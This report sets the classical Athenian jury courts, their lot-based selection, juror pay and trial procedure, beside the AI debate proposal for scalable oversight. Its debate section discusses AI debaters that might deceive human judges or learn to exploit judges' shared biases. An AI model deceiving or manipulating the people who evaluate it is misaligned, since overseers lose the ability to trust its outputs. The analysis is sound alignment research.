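# Athenian Jury Courts as a Precedent for Lay Judges of AI Debates

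## The Athenian jury court and the proposal for AI debate

The dikasterion (plural dikasteria) was the popular court of classical Athens, in which a large body of citizens, drawn by lot, heard two opposed speeches and then voted without discussing the case. These courts decided most of the city's lawsuits and its political trials from the mid-fifth century BCE until 322 BCE. In 2018, three researchers at OpenAI proposed AI debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a human who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Both arrangements leave the decision to people without special knowledge of the matter and rely on two rivals to bring out what those people need to hear. Athens used its courts for well over a century, so they are a natural place to look for what might go right or wrong with AI debate.

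### The courts of Athens

Athenians traced their popular courts to Solon, the lawgiver of the early sixth century, who allowed citizens to appeal to a jury. The fullest ancient account is the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a treatise of the later fourth century attributed to Aristotle, though a pupil may have written it. Aristotle counts the appeal among Solon's three most democratic measures and reports the opinion that it contributed most to the strength of the masses, since whoever controls the votes in court controls the constitution. The larger shift came in 462/1, when the politician Ephialtes took most of the powers of the Areopagus, an old council of former magistrates, and divided them among the Council of Five Hundred, the citizens' Assembly and the courts. Pericles, who led the democracy after him, introduced pay for jurors. According to Aristotle, the city maintained 6,000 jurors.

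The courts had become so important that the oligarchs of 411 abolished public prosecutions, and threatened with death anyone who took a speaker to court over his proposals, before they changed the constitution. Democracy returned, fell again in 404, and was restored in 403 for another eighty years. During those years the courts gained power. They could already quash the Assembly's decrees, and now any new law also needed the approval of a panel of men who had sworn the juror's oath. After defeating Athens in war, Macedon ended the democracy in 322, along with the courts as a democratic institution.

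Bers and Lanni point out in *An Introduction to the Athenian Legal System* that litigants, presiding magistrates and jurors were all laymen, and that Athens had no police to investigate crimes and no district attorneys to prosecute them. Someone therefore had to volunteer to bring each case. Only the injured party could bring a private suit (*dike*), or the victim's family in a case of murder, which went to older courts such as the Areopagus. Any citizen could bring a public suit (*graphe*), which seems to have covered wrongs against the community. Public suits got more time in court and carried heavier penalties, but they were also riskier for the accuser, who owed a fine of 1,000 drachmas, perhaps 500 days' wages for a skilled workman, if he won less than a fifth of the votes.

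The same act could fit several procedures. Ariston, a litigant whose speech survives among those of Demosthenes, told his jurors that a group of drunks had beaten and stripped him during an evening walk through the marketplace. His friends advised him that he could have the defendant arrested as a clothes-stealer, or bring a public suit for *hubris*, an affront to a man's honour that the law left vague. He chose a private suit for assault instead, citing his youth as the reason. No rule of procedure stopped him from talking about *hubris* anyway, and he did so from the first word of his speech to the second-to-last sentence.

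The size of the jury depended on the stakes. Under the rules Aristotle gives, 201 jurors heard a private suit worth up to 1,000 drachmas, more than sixteen times the number on a modern jury of twelve, and 401 heard a larger one. Most public suits went to a court of 500, and for important cases the magistrates combined two or three courts to make 1,000 or 1,500. Bers and Lanni put the upper end at 2,001. Modern accounts usually give 501 where Aristotle gives 500, because the Athenians preferred odd numbers; a tied vote went to the defendant.

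A magistrate chosen by lot presided over the jurors, but he did not cut off irrelevant argument or explain the law. The jurors decided what the law meant as well as what had happened. They gave no reasons, and no higher court could reverse them. Each was called a *dikastes*, a word that falls somewhere between "judge" and "juror". From here on, "juror" always means the Athenian, and "judge" means the person or model that decides an AI debate. There were no advocates in the modern sense. Litigants spoke for themselves, though they could give part of their time to a friend or relative, and those with money could buy a speech from a speechwriter.

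### How anyone knows this

Historians depend heavily on the *Constitution* for court procedure, including its description of the machine that allotted jurors. The Greek text first appeared in print in 1891. According to the translator's preface to *Athenian Constitution*, an editor had to rebuild the last six chapters from many fragments and first printed them as a continuous text in 1903. Those chapters contain nearly everything about how Athens allotted its jurors and ran a trial, but gaps remain, including one in the sentence on the size of the courts. Aristotle also describes the rules of his own day, which are weak evidence for the courts of Pericles a century earlier and cannot show on their own how faithfully officials followed them.

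What litigants said to jurors is better documented, but the evidence is more likely to mislead. Roughly a hundred court speeches survive. Bers and Lanni point out that historians almost never have the speeches from both sides, rarely know who won, and often find that the witness statements and laws are missing or may have been added later. Nearly all the speeches come from wealthy litigants, because booksellers did not think the speeches of men too poor to hire a speechwriter were worth copying. Historians can learn from the surviving speeches what practised writers expected to persuade several hundred ordinary men, but they usually cannot determine whether a given defendant was guilty.

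Aristophanes' *Wasps*, staged in 422 BC, is about an old man addicted to jury service, a habit the audience must have recognised for the joke to work. Bers and Lanni infer from the play that a fifth-century juror had only to arrive early to be sure of a seat. The play gives a sense of the courts' atmosphere, but it is not a sound basis for estimating how many jurors were old or addicted to serving.

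Inscriptions and excavated objects are more reliable evidence but less informative. Inscriptions preserve the official wording of laws and decrees, but the Athenians did not regularly record verdicts. Excavators have found jurors' tickets, a fragment of a water-clock, and bronze ballots. Each ballot is a disc with an axle through it, hollow for the plaintiff and solid for the defendant, as Aristotle describes. These finds confirm that the equipment existed, but we cannot learn from them why jurors voted as they did.

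The sources also disagree about what sort of body a jury was. Hansen (2010), in *The Concepts of Demos, Ekklesia, and Dikasterion in Classical Athens*, separates the inscriptions and speeches, in which democrats addressed one another, from the works of philosophers and historians, many of them hostile to democracy. He argues that only the hostile writers call the jurors the *demos*, the people, and that they mean the common people, the poor. On his view, the court was an institution separate from the Assembly, and Athenians in the fourth century regarded the court as supreme. The older view holds that the court was the people acting as judges. Hansen cites a colleague's remark that practically every later scholar has rejected his conclusions, though hardly any agree about why. The dispute matters for using the courts as a modern precedent because, if a jury was the people, its verdict carried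 authority whether or not it got the facts right.

### Debate as a way of training AI

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses a difficulty in training AI systems. People can show a system how to do some tasks, such as labelling a picture. Other tasks are too hard to demonstrate, but people can still judge the results. Few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, for example, yet anyone can say which of two attempts looks better. The paper is concerned with harder tasks, where a person cannot tell whether an answer is right even after an explanation. It proposes having a second system look for flaws in the first system's answer.

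In the simplest version of AI debate, two systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the systems learn by playing it repeatedly against copies of themselves. To save human time, a model trained to predict human verdicts could decide most of the debates. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate.

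Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The human sees a single line of argument, made up of the points each side thought most damaging to the other, rather than a full list of destinations and their merits. The argument ends when one debater has nothing left to say that could change the human's mind.

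The proposal for AI debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, the hope is that the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. An example shows why it might hold. Suppose two debaters can see a photograph and the judge cannot. The honest debater says that it shows a cat and points to the cat's green eye. The liar, who has claimed it shows a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. But grass would continue above and below that spot, and the photograph shows no green there. The liar's inventions have to fit all the facts around them, so the honest debater can refute one by pointing to a single fact it doesn't fit.

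A mathematical version of this hope replaces the human with a procedure *H* that can only do quick checks. If *H* answers a question *q* alone, it can settle only easy questions, the class that computer scientists call P. If one system may offer a piece of evidence *x* for *H* to check, *H* can settle questions in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. If an opponent may then reply with any *y*, the first system wins only if some *x* exists such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) comes out in its favour for every possible *y*. Each further exchange expands the range of questions *H* can settle. When the number of exchanges can grow with the size of the question, that range includes PSPACE, every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

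Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge could do this. One debater states how many primes there are below about a million, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and the opponent says which. The first debater must then split that half in the same way, and the process repeats. After about twenty halvings, the dispute is over a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues rightly call these results only analogies, because the proof assumes perfect play and a judge who never errs in the final check.

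At the time they had no formal evidence about human judges. In the one experiment they reported, debate raised accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent, but the judge was an image classifier. Later that year *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) questioned whether the proposal's central assumption holds for statements that nobody can easily fact-check, and whether humans can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. The second concern would have been familiar to Athenian litigants whose opponents had hired speechwriters.

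### Why Athens, and why values

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), which announced the idea on 3 May 2018, likened the debaters to expert witnesses arguing to convince a jury. Irving and colleagues called existing debates between humans, particularly legal argument, a useful analogy, and thought that knowing when legal argument reaches the truth would help in designing debates between machines. Neither comparison is with Athens, so the detailed parallel drawn here is this report's own inference and doesn't have their authority. This report makes the comparison with Athens because a modern jury hears expert witnesses under the supervision of a professional who excludes evidence and explains the law, whereas the judge of an AI debate gets some written instructions and then, like the Athenian juror, hears two interested parties without professional help.

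The choice of judge matters most when nobody can check the verdict. If the question is which digit a picture shows, the experimenter knows the answer, so they can score every judge and drop those who do badly. Another question from Irving and colleagues is whether to interview Eve, given her CV. Part of that question is factual, but whether promise should outweigh experience, or a long gap in employment should count against her, depends on what the judges care about. Two panels could follow the same debate, make no factual mistakes, and still reach opposite verdicts, so the choice of panel partly determines the answer.

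Irving and colleagues recognized some of this. They worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion, and conceded that a person might trust debate to tell cats from dogs but still doubt it for complex moral questions. OpenAI left value-laden questions and biased judges for later tests. The paper's possible remedies include a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, its closest equivalent to a dikasterion, and extra weight for people who judge well, as measured by agreement with the majority or by separate tests of reasoning. These measures of good judgment are much less useful for questions of value, because agreement with the majority shows only that a judge resembles the rest of the panel, and a high reasoning score does not show that a judge has good priorities.

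Athenian jurors often worked in the same position. Aristotle remarks that because Solon's laws were not simple and explicit, disputes were bound to arise and the courts had to decide every matter. Nobody could have checked Ariston's jurors against a definition of *hubris*. The city's answer was to use many jurors and to let the lot choose them, and that suggests an argument from precedent:

1. Large bodies of people chosen by lot resist corruption.
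2. Laypeople can pick the better of two opposed cases.
3. AI debate resembles the Athenian trial in the respects that matter.

If all of these premises are true, a large panel chosen by lot is a promising judge for AI debates, especially debates about values. The premises are independent, and the conclusion needs all of them. For example, a jury that nobody can bribe may still be wrong in good faith. "Better" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the more persuasive case or the better founded one. A court can settle disputes for generations by choosing the more persuasive case, but AI debate is useful only if the judge chooses the better founded one.

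The claim of resemblance seems the most open to objection, since Irving and colleagues list ways that AI debate departs from legal argument. Their debaters choose what to argue and may even argue for the same answer, while an Athenian defendant could not choose his side. A debater should lose if one flaw in its argument is exposed, even if its other points are good, but no rule required an Athenian juror to vote that way. An Athenian verdict also settled one case, whereas a verdict in AI debate is a training signal. If the judges share a weakness, thousands of such verdicts will teach a system how to exploit it.

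## How jurors were chosen by lot

A larger jury does not correct a weakness that most jurors share, so it matters who the Athenian jurors were. That depended on which men volunteered and how the city chose among those who turned up. Historians know far more about the selection, at least for about 330 BCE, by which time the Athenians had replaced simpler methods.

### The panel and its tickets

Each year Athens formed a panel of 6,000 men and filled all its juries from it. Lanni (2026), in *Civic Engagement and the Athenian Jury*, thinks the panel was chosen by lot, probably from men who had volunteered. According to Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution*, a juror had to be over thirty, owe nothing to the state and have kept his civil rights. A man who served without these qualifications faced trial, and if the jurors fined him, he stayed in prison until he had paid both the fine and any debt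 he already owed the state. Todd (1990), in *Lady Chatterley's Lover and the Attic orators*, cites Pyrrhos, an aristocrat whom the Athenians executed for this offence.

Every panel member had a ticket (*pinakion*) with his name, his father's name, his deme (the local district where his family was registered) and one of the ten letters from alpha to kappa. The letters split each tribe's jurors into ten sections of roughly equal size. Aristotle describes boxwood tickets, but the surviving ones are bronze. *Life, Death and Litigation in the Athenian Agora* (Lang 1994) illustrates one that belonged to a man called Demophanes. Many surviving tickets show traces of an earlier owner's name. According to Lanni, the archaeologist John Kroll inferred from this that men competed for places on the panel.

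### A day's draw

On a court day the men of each tribe went to their own entrance, where ten chests stood, one for each letter. Each man dropped his ticket into the chest with his letter on it. The nine archons, the city's senior magistrates, each ran the draw for one tribe, and a clerk ran it for the tenth. After a servant had shaken the chests, the archon or clerk drew one ticket from each, and its owner became the ticket-hanger for that letter. He was sure of a place on a jury, and he hung the tickets from his chest in the column with the same letter. Aristotle explains in the *Athenian Constitution* that the ticket-hanger was drawn by lot because a man who always did the job might tamper with the results.

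The columns were part of the kleroterion, or allotment machine, an upright slab with rows of slots and a tube down one side. Frederic Kenyon, who translated the treatise before anyone had identified the machines, took "kleroterion" to mean a room. Each tribe had two machines with five columns each, which gave every letter a column. The archon loaded the tube with black and white cubes, one for every five tickets, and drew them out one at a time. Each cube decided a row of five tickets, whose owners became jurors if the cube was white and went home if it was black. Aristotle doesn't mention rows, but using one cube for every five tickets on a machine with five columns strongly implies them.

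Each man who got a place then drew a counter from a vase to determine his court, and showed it to the archon. The counter bore a letter from lambda onwards, which stood for one of that day's courts. The section letters stopped at kappa, so nobody could confuse the two. The archon threw the man's ticket into a chest marked for his court, and an attendant gave him a staff in the court's colour, which matched the paint on the lintel above its door. Servants carried the chests to the courts, where officials later called the jurors by name, returned their tickets and paid them. A juror who tried to enter a different court would have been carrying the wrong staff, and his ticket and pay would have been at the court he was assigned to.

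The lot also decided which letter stood for which court and which magistrate presided there. According to the next chapter in the IntraText copy of the treatise, once the jurors were inside, the magistrate drew one ticket from each tribe's chest, and then five of those ten. One of the five looked after the water-clock and the other four counted the votes. Including the annual lot for the panel and the draw for ticket-hangers, there were seven draws.

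### A worked example

Suppose three courts of 500 are due to sit. They need 1,500 jurors, or 150 from each tribe. Each white cube selects five men, so each tribe needs 30 white cubes, 15 for each machine. Suppose also that 200 men from one tribe turn up, 20 for each letter. Their tickets fill 20 rows on each machine, so the archon puts 20 cubes in each, 15 white and 5 black. Each man therefore has a 15 in 20, or 75 per cent, chance of serving.

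The ticket-hangers get places without a cube. If their tickets stay off the machines, the other 190 men fill 19 rows on each machine, and the archon needs only 14 white cubes for each. A man still in the draw then has a 14 in 19 chance of a place, about 74 per cent. Each man also had a 1 in 20 chance of becoming a ticket-hanger, so his chance over the whole procedure is still exactly 75 per cent.

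Attendance would rarely have been so even. Aristotle doesn't say what happened when one column was shorter than the others, so this part of the example is reconstruction. Suppose only 16 men with the letter epsilon turn up at one machine, along with 20 for each of the other four letters. The machine then has 16 full rows and 4 rows with a gap. The archon could draw a cube for every row, or he could ignore the incomplete rows and send the men in them home.

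| | A cube for every row | Full rows only |
|---|---|---|
| Rows in the draw | 20 | 16 |
| White and black cubes | 15 and 5 | 15 and 1 |
| Jurors chosen (75 needed) | 71 to 75 | 75 |
| Chance for a man with a common letter | 75% | 75% |
| Chance for a man with the letter epsilon | 75% | 94% |

Drawing for every row gives all 96 men the same chance, but it almost always selects a few jurors too few. Drawing only for full rows selects exactly 75, but 16 men go home without a draw, and anyone with the scarce letter is nearly certain of a seat. The 75 per cent chance for common letters assumes that a man's position in his column is random. The draw could guarantee both an exact number of jurors and an equal chance for every man only if the columns were even.

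Drawing by row also linked the chances of men in the same row. In the even example, two men in different rows both get places about 55 per cent of the time. Two men in the same row both get places 75 per cent of the time, because the same cube determines both results. Drawing by row was faster, since a machine with 100 tickets needed 20 cubes instead of 100. It also ensured that each full column supplied the same number of jurors.

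The draw for courts then split up the rows. If the vase held 50 counters for each of the three courts, the chance that all five men from a row drew the same court was about 1 in 93. The archon could have saved time by using cubes in several colours, one for each court and black for rejection, but that would have sent whole rows into court together. So the draw for courts, one of the apparently redundant layers, did something that the cubes alone did not.

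### What historians dispute

Nobody knows how a juror got his letter. Sterling Dow, who in the 1930s worked out how the machines operated, assumed that officials assigned the letters at random. Carawan (2015), in *Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria*, thinks that in the 390s a juror's letter depended on his deme. Each tribe combined demes from three parts of Attica, the territory of Athens: the city, the coast and the inland districts. Carawan argues that if the letters followed that division, every row of five would have included at least one man from each part, and the juries would have been regionally balanced.

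The tickets are evidence against Carawan's scheme for Aristotle's time. Sing (2021), in *The Rates of Jury Pay and Assembly Pay in Fourth-Century Athens*, points to three that belonged to men from the deme of Phalerum. They carry at least three different letters, where Carawan's scheme predicts two. Three tickets are a small sample, but Carawan had already conceded that his scheme might not hold for the second half of the fourth century, the period Aristotle describes.

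The number of draws is also a puzzle. The Athenians were willing to take men by the row to save time, so Dow wondered why they didn't build machines with ten columns and halve the number of cubes. Aristotle usually explains a draw as a precaution against cheating. Carawan finds the precautions excessive for that purpose and mentions Victor Bers's suggestion that the procedure mattered as a symbol. The two explanations are compatible, since a draw that thousands of men could watch might have reassured them that the courts were honest, even if a simpler draw would have been as hard to rig.

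Most of the surviving allotment machines are too late to be of much help as evidence for the procedure Aristotle describes. Papazarkadas, in *Courts, Magistrates and Allotment Procedures*, publishes the top of a marble machine that the Greek Archaeological Service found in Athens in 2003. It is the fourth known example to bear the name of Habron, the treasurer in charge of court fees. Stephen Tracy, an authority on Athenian lettering, had dated Habron's machines to about 180 BCE, but Papazarkadas prefers the 160s. The only machine with a firm date belongs to 162/1, and in 164/3 the Athenians reused two older machines to inscribe decrees on, which suggests that they were replacing their stock. Habron was still active in 156/5. If Papazarkadas is right, the inscribed machines are more than a century and a half later than Aristotle's procedure.

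Some of the machines may not have been used for juries. One of the two reused stones had 300 slots, apparently in six columns. That layout would suit a later period when Athens had twelve tribes, and scholars have assumed that the Council used the machine. agathe.gr's *Fragment of an allotment machine (kleroterion)* likewise assigns another piece to the Council House, where it was probably used to select committees.

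The stones confirm that the machines had columns of slots for tickets and some attachment down the side, but no tube survives. According to *Kleroterion* (2023), a report on a digital reconstruction, the tube was probably bronze and removable, and nobody knows how it released one lot at a time. The lots may have been balls instead of cubes. The fragments also differ in their numbers of slots and columns, and no find proves that the machines worked in pairs, so the evidence for two machines per tribe is Aristotle's text. The digital model has five columns of 50 slots. Twenty machines of that size would have held 5,000 tickets, too few for the whole panel, though the panel probably never turned up in full.

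Still, the later machines probably descend from the ones Aristotle knew. Papazarkadas cites a decree of 284/3 that honours a magistrate for supervising the allotment of the courts justly, so allotment either continued or was revived after the democracy fell in 322. The stones are reasonable evidence for the general design of the machines in 330, but not for their details.

### An equal chance is not a representative sample

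The lot gave roughly equal chances to the men who came, so a jury tended to resemble the crowd at the entrances that morning. It could resemble the citizens as a whole only if that crowd did. Lang therefore goes too far in writing that the lot, the large numbers and the random assignment of cases made juries "truly representative".

Most adults in Athens could never serve as jurors. The city excluded women, slaves and metics (resident foreigners), as well as citizens under thirty. Sing works with an estimate of 30,000 citizens in the later fourth century, about 40 per cent of them under thirty. That leaves some 18,000 men old enough to serve, about one in three of whom were on the panel.

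By Sing's estimates, about 57 per cent of citizens over thirty were under 45, 31 per cent were between 45 and 59, and 11 or 12 per cent were sixty or older. A representative jury would have had the same proportions. If men of sixty and over had volunteered at three times the rate of younger citizens, they would have made up about 28 per cent of the volunteers, and of an average jury. A larger jury would not have corrected this imbalance. A jury of 1,500 would match the volunteers more closely than a jury of 500, but it would still exclude citizens who did not volunteer.

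The procedure balanced the tribes, because each sent the same number of jurors. Every tribe also included men from all over Attica. In Sing's figures, 23 per cent of the juror pool came from city demes, 42 per cent from the coast and 35 per cent from inland. The proportions in the Council of Five Hundred, which had fixed quotas for each deme, were similar, at 26, 39 and 35 per cent. But a juror's deme doesn't show where he lived, because a man kept his family's deme even if he moved. A juror whose ticket named an inland village could have lived a short walk from the courts, and most of the tickets with a known findspot come from around the city.

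### Who could afford to serve

Jury pay began at two obols a day in the middle of the fifth century and rose to three in 425. It then stayed at three obols for about a century while wages rose. Lanni gives a daily wage of one drachma (six obols) at the end of the fifth century and between nine and fifteen obols in the second half of the fourth. A juror's pay therefore fell from half a day's wage to between a third and a fifth. The Assembly eventually paid six obols for an ordinary meeting and nine for a principal one, although its meetings lasted only part of a day.

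Jurors also earned little over a year. Lanni reports Hansen's estimate that the courts sat on 175 to 225 days a year and needed 1,500 to 2,000 jurors each time. Spread over 6,000 men, that comes to 44 to 75 days of service each, worth about 22 to 38 drachmas. A labourer paid two drachmas a day could earn as much in two or three weeks. The daily pay of three obols could still feed a man, though anyone who gave up a day's work for it lost money. Sing notes that Xenophon, writing in the 350s, considered three obols enough to maintain a citizen for a day, and that public slaves received the same amount for their keep in 329/8.

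Historians disagree about what kind of man would accept those terms. The jurors in *Wasps* are old and poor, but the play is weak evidence. Isocrates, a writer of political pamphlets, complained in the fourth century that citizens were drawing lots outside the courts for the necessities of life. He was not a neutral witness either, and Todd observes that he could hardly have said this to a democratic jury.

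A. H. M. Jones argued in 1957 that fourth-century jurors were mostly comfortable men, because the pay had become too low to attract the able-bodied poor. He also relied on court speeches, in which litigants seemed to expect jurors to sympathise with people who paid the property tax. According to Todd, the tax fell on perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of citizens. The speeches are weak evidence of jurors' wealth. Todd notes that other scholars have suggested that everyone disliked the tax after years of war, and that poor jurors may have enjoyed being addressed as prosperous men.

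M. M. Markle replied in 1985 that three obols still bought enough food for poor citizens to serve. He even argued that the old juror in *Wasps* is a rich man pretending to be poor, though Todd doubts this would have been much of a joke. Todd's more serious objection is that if jurors came because the pay covered their living costs, and the pay kept falling behind wages, Markle needs to explain how the city could still find 6,000 jurors every year.

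Todd thinks that most jurors were farmers, for whom the pay was a supplement and not a living. A farmer gained little from an extra day in the fields in a quiet season, so three obols were worth having, especially to a man past his physical prime. Todd thinks that a farmer needed to work no more than 200 days a year. Sing, using a more detailed model of Greek farming, puts the figure at 245 to 280, which would leave 85 to 120 days free. With a 75 per cent chance of selection, a man had to turn up on about 67 days to serve on 50, so jury service would have taken up more than half of his free time.

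Sing agrees that the jurors were mainly men who lived by their own work and were neither rich nor destitute. He argues that the keenest volunteers were those with grown-up children, who could run the farm or workshop while their father was in court. These men lost less by serving, so the falling value of the pay was less likely to put them off. Others gradually dropped out, and juries became less diverse. The city had no pressing reason to raise the pay, since enough men still came.

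Sing's explanation accounts for the steady supply of volunteers better than Markle's does, and it fits the ancient jokes about elderly jurors without implying that every juror was poor. It is still an inference from household economics, because no list of jurors with their ages and property survives. Tickets found in graves can't replace such a list because, as Todd points out, a very poor man had more reason than most to be proud of his citizenship, and so perhaps to want his ticket buried with him.

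### Why they came

If the pay was so poor, jurors may have had other reasons for coming. Lanni compares them with modern voters, who vote even though a single vote almost never decides an election. Political scientists have offered four explanations: material reward, social reward, a sense of duty, and the satisfaction of expressing a view. Lanni considers each for Athens and concludes that the last probably mattered most.

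Pay alone seems to Lanni too little to explain why thousands of men came to the courts, some from a distance, with no guarantee of a seat. Jury service also brought little social reward. The city gave jurors no crowns or honours, speakers who listed their services to Athens left out jury duty, and no surviving gravestone mentions it. Jurors could even face reproach from bystanders or their own families over an unpopular verdict. No law obliged anyone to volunteer, and Lanni finds no hint that panel members were expected to attend on any particular number of days.

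That leaves the satisfaction of judging, which Lanni divides into two parts. First, ordinary men got to judge the rich and powerful. The old juror in *Wasps* boasts that big men wait for him at the court railings and beg, and that he is as great as Zeus. Second, jurors got to decide what counted as decent behaviour. For example, Lanni cites the case of Epicrates, who wanted to buy the freedom of an enslaved boy he had fallen in love with. The owner, Athenogenes, persuaded him to buy the boy outright instead, together with the boy's father and brother and the perfume shop they ran. Epicrates barely listened to the contract, and then found he had taken on the father's large debts. The law provided only that voluntary agreements were binding, so the jurors had to decide whether Athenogenes deserved to lose for being unscrupulous or Epicrates deserved the debts for being careless.

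Lanni reaches her conclusion partly by ruling out alternatives, and some of her best positive evidence comes from a character in a comedy. She accepts that jurors had several motives and that nobody can measure how much each one mattered. Sing treats pay as the main incentive, at least for men who could spare the time. Both accounts can be true of the same juror, who might have come for the pleasure of judging but would have stayed home if three obols had not covered part of what attending cost him.

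On either account, the volunteers differed from the men who stayed away. The second draw limited this self-selection, because a man who did not know which court he would enter could seldom volunteer for a particular case. But it could not stop men who liked judging in general from volunteering more often. The machines selected fairly among the volunteers, but if Lanni is right, men who enjoyed passing judgment on the rich volunteered more often than their neighbours.

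## What jurors heard and how they voted

A public suit took up a court's whole day, and the jurors voted that same day. Speeches from both sides survive for only a few of these suits, including the trial of Ctesiphon in 330 BCE. Ctesiphon had proposed that Athens award the politician Demosthenes a gold crown and announce the honour in the theatre. Aeschines, a rival of Demosthenes, charged that the proposal was illegal, which stopped the Assembly from voting on it. Harris (2019), in *The Crown Trial and Athenian Legal Procedure in Public Cases*, dates the charge to 336 and notes that the accuser could choose when to take it to court. Aeschines waited six years. By then Alexander of Macedon had defeated the Persian king, and it was a good moment to accuse Demosthenes of taking Persian gold.

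Ctesiphon was the defendant, but the surviving defence speech is the one Demosthenes gave as his supporting speaker. Devereaux writes in *How to Polis 101, Part IIc* that a herald announced each stage of a trial and a clerk read out the documents. The accuser began after the clerk had read the charge.

### Speeches against the clock

Aeschines told the jurors that a trial like this one had three parts: one for the accuser, one for the defence and, if the jurors convicted, one for the penalty. The *Athenian Constitution* calls this a measured day. It applied when the penalty could be death, exile, imprisonment, confiscation or loss of civil rights. The Athenians based its length on the short days of a midwinter month, presumably so that a trial could finish before dark at any time of year. An official timed the two sides with equal amounts of water in a water-clock, a vessel that drained through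 a small tube.

In private suits the amount of water depended on the sum in dispute. Each side had ten measures for its first speech and three for its second if the case was worth more than 5,000 drachmas, and five and two if it was worth less than 1,000. A clock from the Agora, the city's main square, holds two measures and runs for about six minutes, so each side had only about forty minutes in even the largest private suits. Aristotle doesn't say why the shares were equal, but they kept a rich man from speaking longer than a poor one, and the time limit made both leave out their weaker points.

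The clock also affected how much evidence a speaker used. In a private suit, the official stopped the water whenever the clerk read out a law or a witness statement, so documents took none of the speaker's time. On a measured day, the official let the water run, so every law that Aeschines had the clerk read used up time he could have spent arguing.

The accuser spoke first. Lang notes that both sides usually spoke twice in private suits, but in a public suit each side spoke only once, so the accuser had to answer the defence before hearing it. Aeschines warned the jurors that Demosthenes would deny having been an official when Ctesiphon proposed the crown. The published version of Demosthenes' speech contains no such argument, and Harris remarks that accusers were capable of predicting arguments their opponents never made. An accuser could gain by inventing a weak defence and refuting it.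 The defence had the advantage of speaking last, so it could make new allegations that the accuser could not answer.

### Laws, witnesses and questions

Litigants found the relevant laws themselves and brought copies for the clerk. Neither the clerk nor the magistrate explained them. The penalties for citing a fake law were severe, but a speaker could interpret a real one as he liked.

One of the laws at issue in Ctesiphon's trial forbade the city to crown an official who had not yet passed the audit at the end of his term. Demosthenes had been in charge of repairing part of the city walls, and had not yet passed his audit when Ctesiphon proposed crowning him. Aeschines argued that the law therefore ruled out any crown. Demosthenes replied that it covered only honours for a man's conduct in office, whereas Ctesiphon was honouring him for adding his own money to the repairs, and he cited earlier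 decrees that had done the same for others. Harris thinks Demosthenes was right, partly because several inscriptions record similar honours. The jurors could not consult a collection of inscriptions, so they had to choose between two interpretations, each from a man who stood to gain by it.

Because the courts had no neutral expert, a speaker's main reason not to misrepresent a law was that his opponent might expose him. Some speakers still misrepresented laws badly. In another case that Harris discusses, a decree said that anyone who killed a certain general would be *agogimos*, a word that normally meant liable to extradition. The accuser, Euthycles, told the jurors that the decree would let captors torture and maim the suspect without a trial.

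Too much legal learning could also count against a speaker, so one with a sound but technical point had to make it sound like common sense. Christ, in *Sycophancy and Attitudes to Litigation*, explains that litigants avoided seeming too expert because educated men had better access to the written laws than most jurors did. Demosthenes, speaking against Aeschines, told the jurors that he doubted they had understood most of Aeschines' comparison of the laws, that he had not followed much of it himself, and that he would give them a plain argument about what was right.

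The clerk read out witness statements too. Most private suits went to an arbitrator before they came to court, and if either side appealed, officials sealed both sides' evidence in jars. Lang explains that litigants could use only this evidence at the trial. The rule prevented surprises and gave litigants a reason to produce everything at the arbitration or to delay the sealing. Ariston, who sued over the beating in the marketplace, accused his opponent, Conon, of stalling this way when Conon offered his slaves for questioning under torture. The most serious cases went straight to trial.

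A litigant could question his opponent, who had to answer, but he could not cross-examine witnesses. The best-known example is in Plato's *Apology*, a literary version of Socrates' speech at his trial in 399 BC. Socrates questions his accuser Meletus and reminds him that the law requires him to answer. Few surviving speeches contain such exchanges, perhaps because the opponent's answers used up the questioner's speaking time.

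A litigant who thought a witness had lied could protest against the evidence. Just before the vote, the crier asked whether either side wished to protest, and according to the *Athenian Constitution*, no protest was valid once voting had begun. This prevented a litigant from waiting for the result and challenging the witnesses only if he lost, though Aristotle doesn't say that this was the rule's purpose.

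### The jurors' oath and the duty to keep to the point

All 6,000 jurors had sworn an oath at the start of their year, on a hill outside the city walls. No reliable copy survives. Sørensen (2018), in *Hippodamus of Miletus and the Character of the Athenian Dikastic Oath*, considers only two clauses certain, in which jurors swore to vote according to the laws and according to their most just consideration. The standard reconstruction, which Max Fränkel published in 1878, adds promises to listen to both sides equally, vote only on the charge, and show neither favour nor enmity. It ends with a curse on any juror who broke his word. Fränkel assembled it from quotations and allusions in many speeches and later reference works, so some of its details are doubtful.

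Historians disagree about the oath's clause on justice. Some think it applied to every case, so a juror could set the law aside if following it seemed unfair. Others think it applied only where no law covered the matter. On the first reading, a defendant could admit that he had broken the law and still ask for an acquittal, but on the second he would be asking the jurors to break their oath.

Litigants in private suits also swore to keep to the point. The *Athenian Constitution* doesn't mention this oath for public suits, and no magistrate enforced it in private ones. Aeschines complained at Ctesiphon's trial that defendants had taken to accusing their accusers, until jurors forgot what they were judging and voted on something else. He was not impartial, since he expected Demosthenes to do this. But Bers (2009), in *Performance as Evidence*, thinks jurors often cared more about which litigant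 was the better Athenian than about which had the better case. If Bers is right, a speaker had good reason to praise his own public record and attack his opponent's, even if he had sworn to keep to the point.

### The secret ballot

The jurors voted as soon as the speeches ended. Officials handed each juror two bronze discs, one with a hollow axle for the accuser and one with a solid axle for the defendant. They did this in full view of the litigants so that nobody could receive two of the same kind. Each juror gripped the axles so that the litigants could not see which was which, then dropped the disc he wanted to count into a bronze urn and the other into a wooden one. The lid of the bronze urn had a slot that took one disc at a time.

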